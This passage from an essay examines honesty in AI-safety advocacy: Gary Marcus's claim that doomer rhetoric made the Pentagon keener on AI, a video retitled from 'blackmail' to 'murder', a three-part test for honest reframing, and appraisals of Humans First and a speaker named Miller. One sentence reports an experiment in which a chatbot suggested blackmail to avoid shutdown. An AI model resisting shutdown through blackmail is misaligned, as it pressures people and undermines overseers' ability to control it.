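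Plain speech also has risks. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus argues that years of talk about all-powerful machines unintentionally made Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, more eager to have them. This is plausible, because a weapon that could end the world sounds worth having, but any honest description of very powerful AI would carry the same risk.

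Seeking attention can also distort a message that its author believes. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but people who saw only the title would not have known that it came from an experiment.

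### A test for honest reframing

These disputes suggest a test with three conditions: the speaker believes the claim, discloses the funding, and would say the same to another audience. The last condition allows a campaigner to talk about children to parents and about weapons to generals, but not to tell one group something that would embarrass the campaigner if the other group heard it.

Humans First appears sincere. Kremer says she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children, and her critics have produced no evidence that she is pretending. But the group is not open enough about its funding, because it has not published the size of the loan or said whether it has other donors.

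It also struggles to meet the last condition. It tells the press that it is a conservative movement, but Green Party members organise some of its protests. On the day of her own protest, Spaziani learned from a journalist that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. She didn't mind, but some of the people she was trying to recruit would have.

Miller does better. Nobody has questioned his funding, and he told the conference that he advises a company that makes an AI matchmaking app. He also met the last condition by posting the whole talk, insults included, where the people he had insulted would read it. He falls short on belief, but only about religion. He could have said that he was an agnostic who thought believers had a great deal to lose. Humans First needs an equally small fix, and could start by publishing how much it owes.
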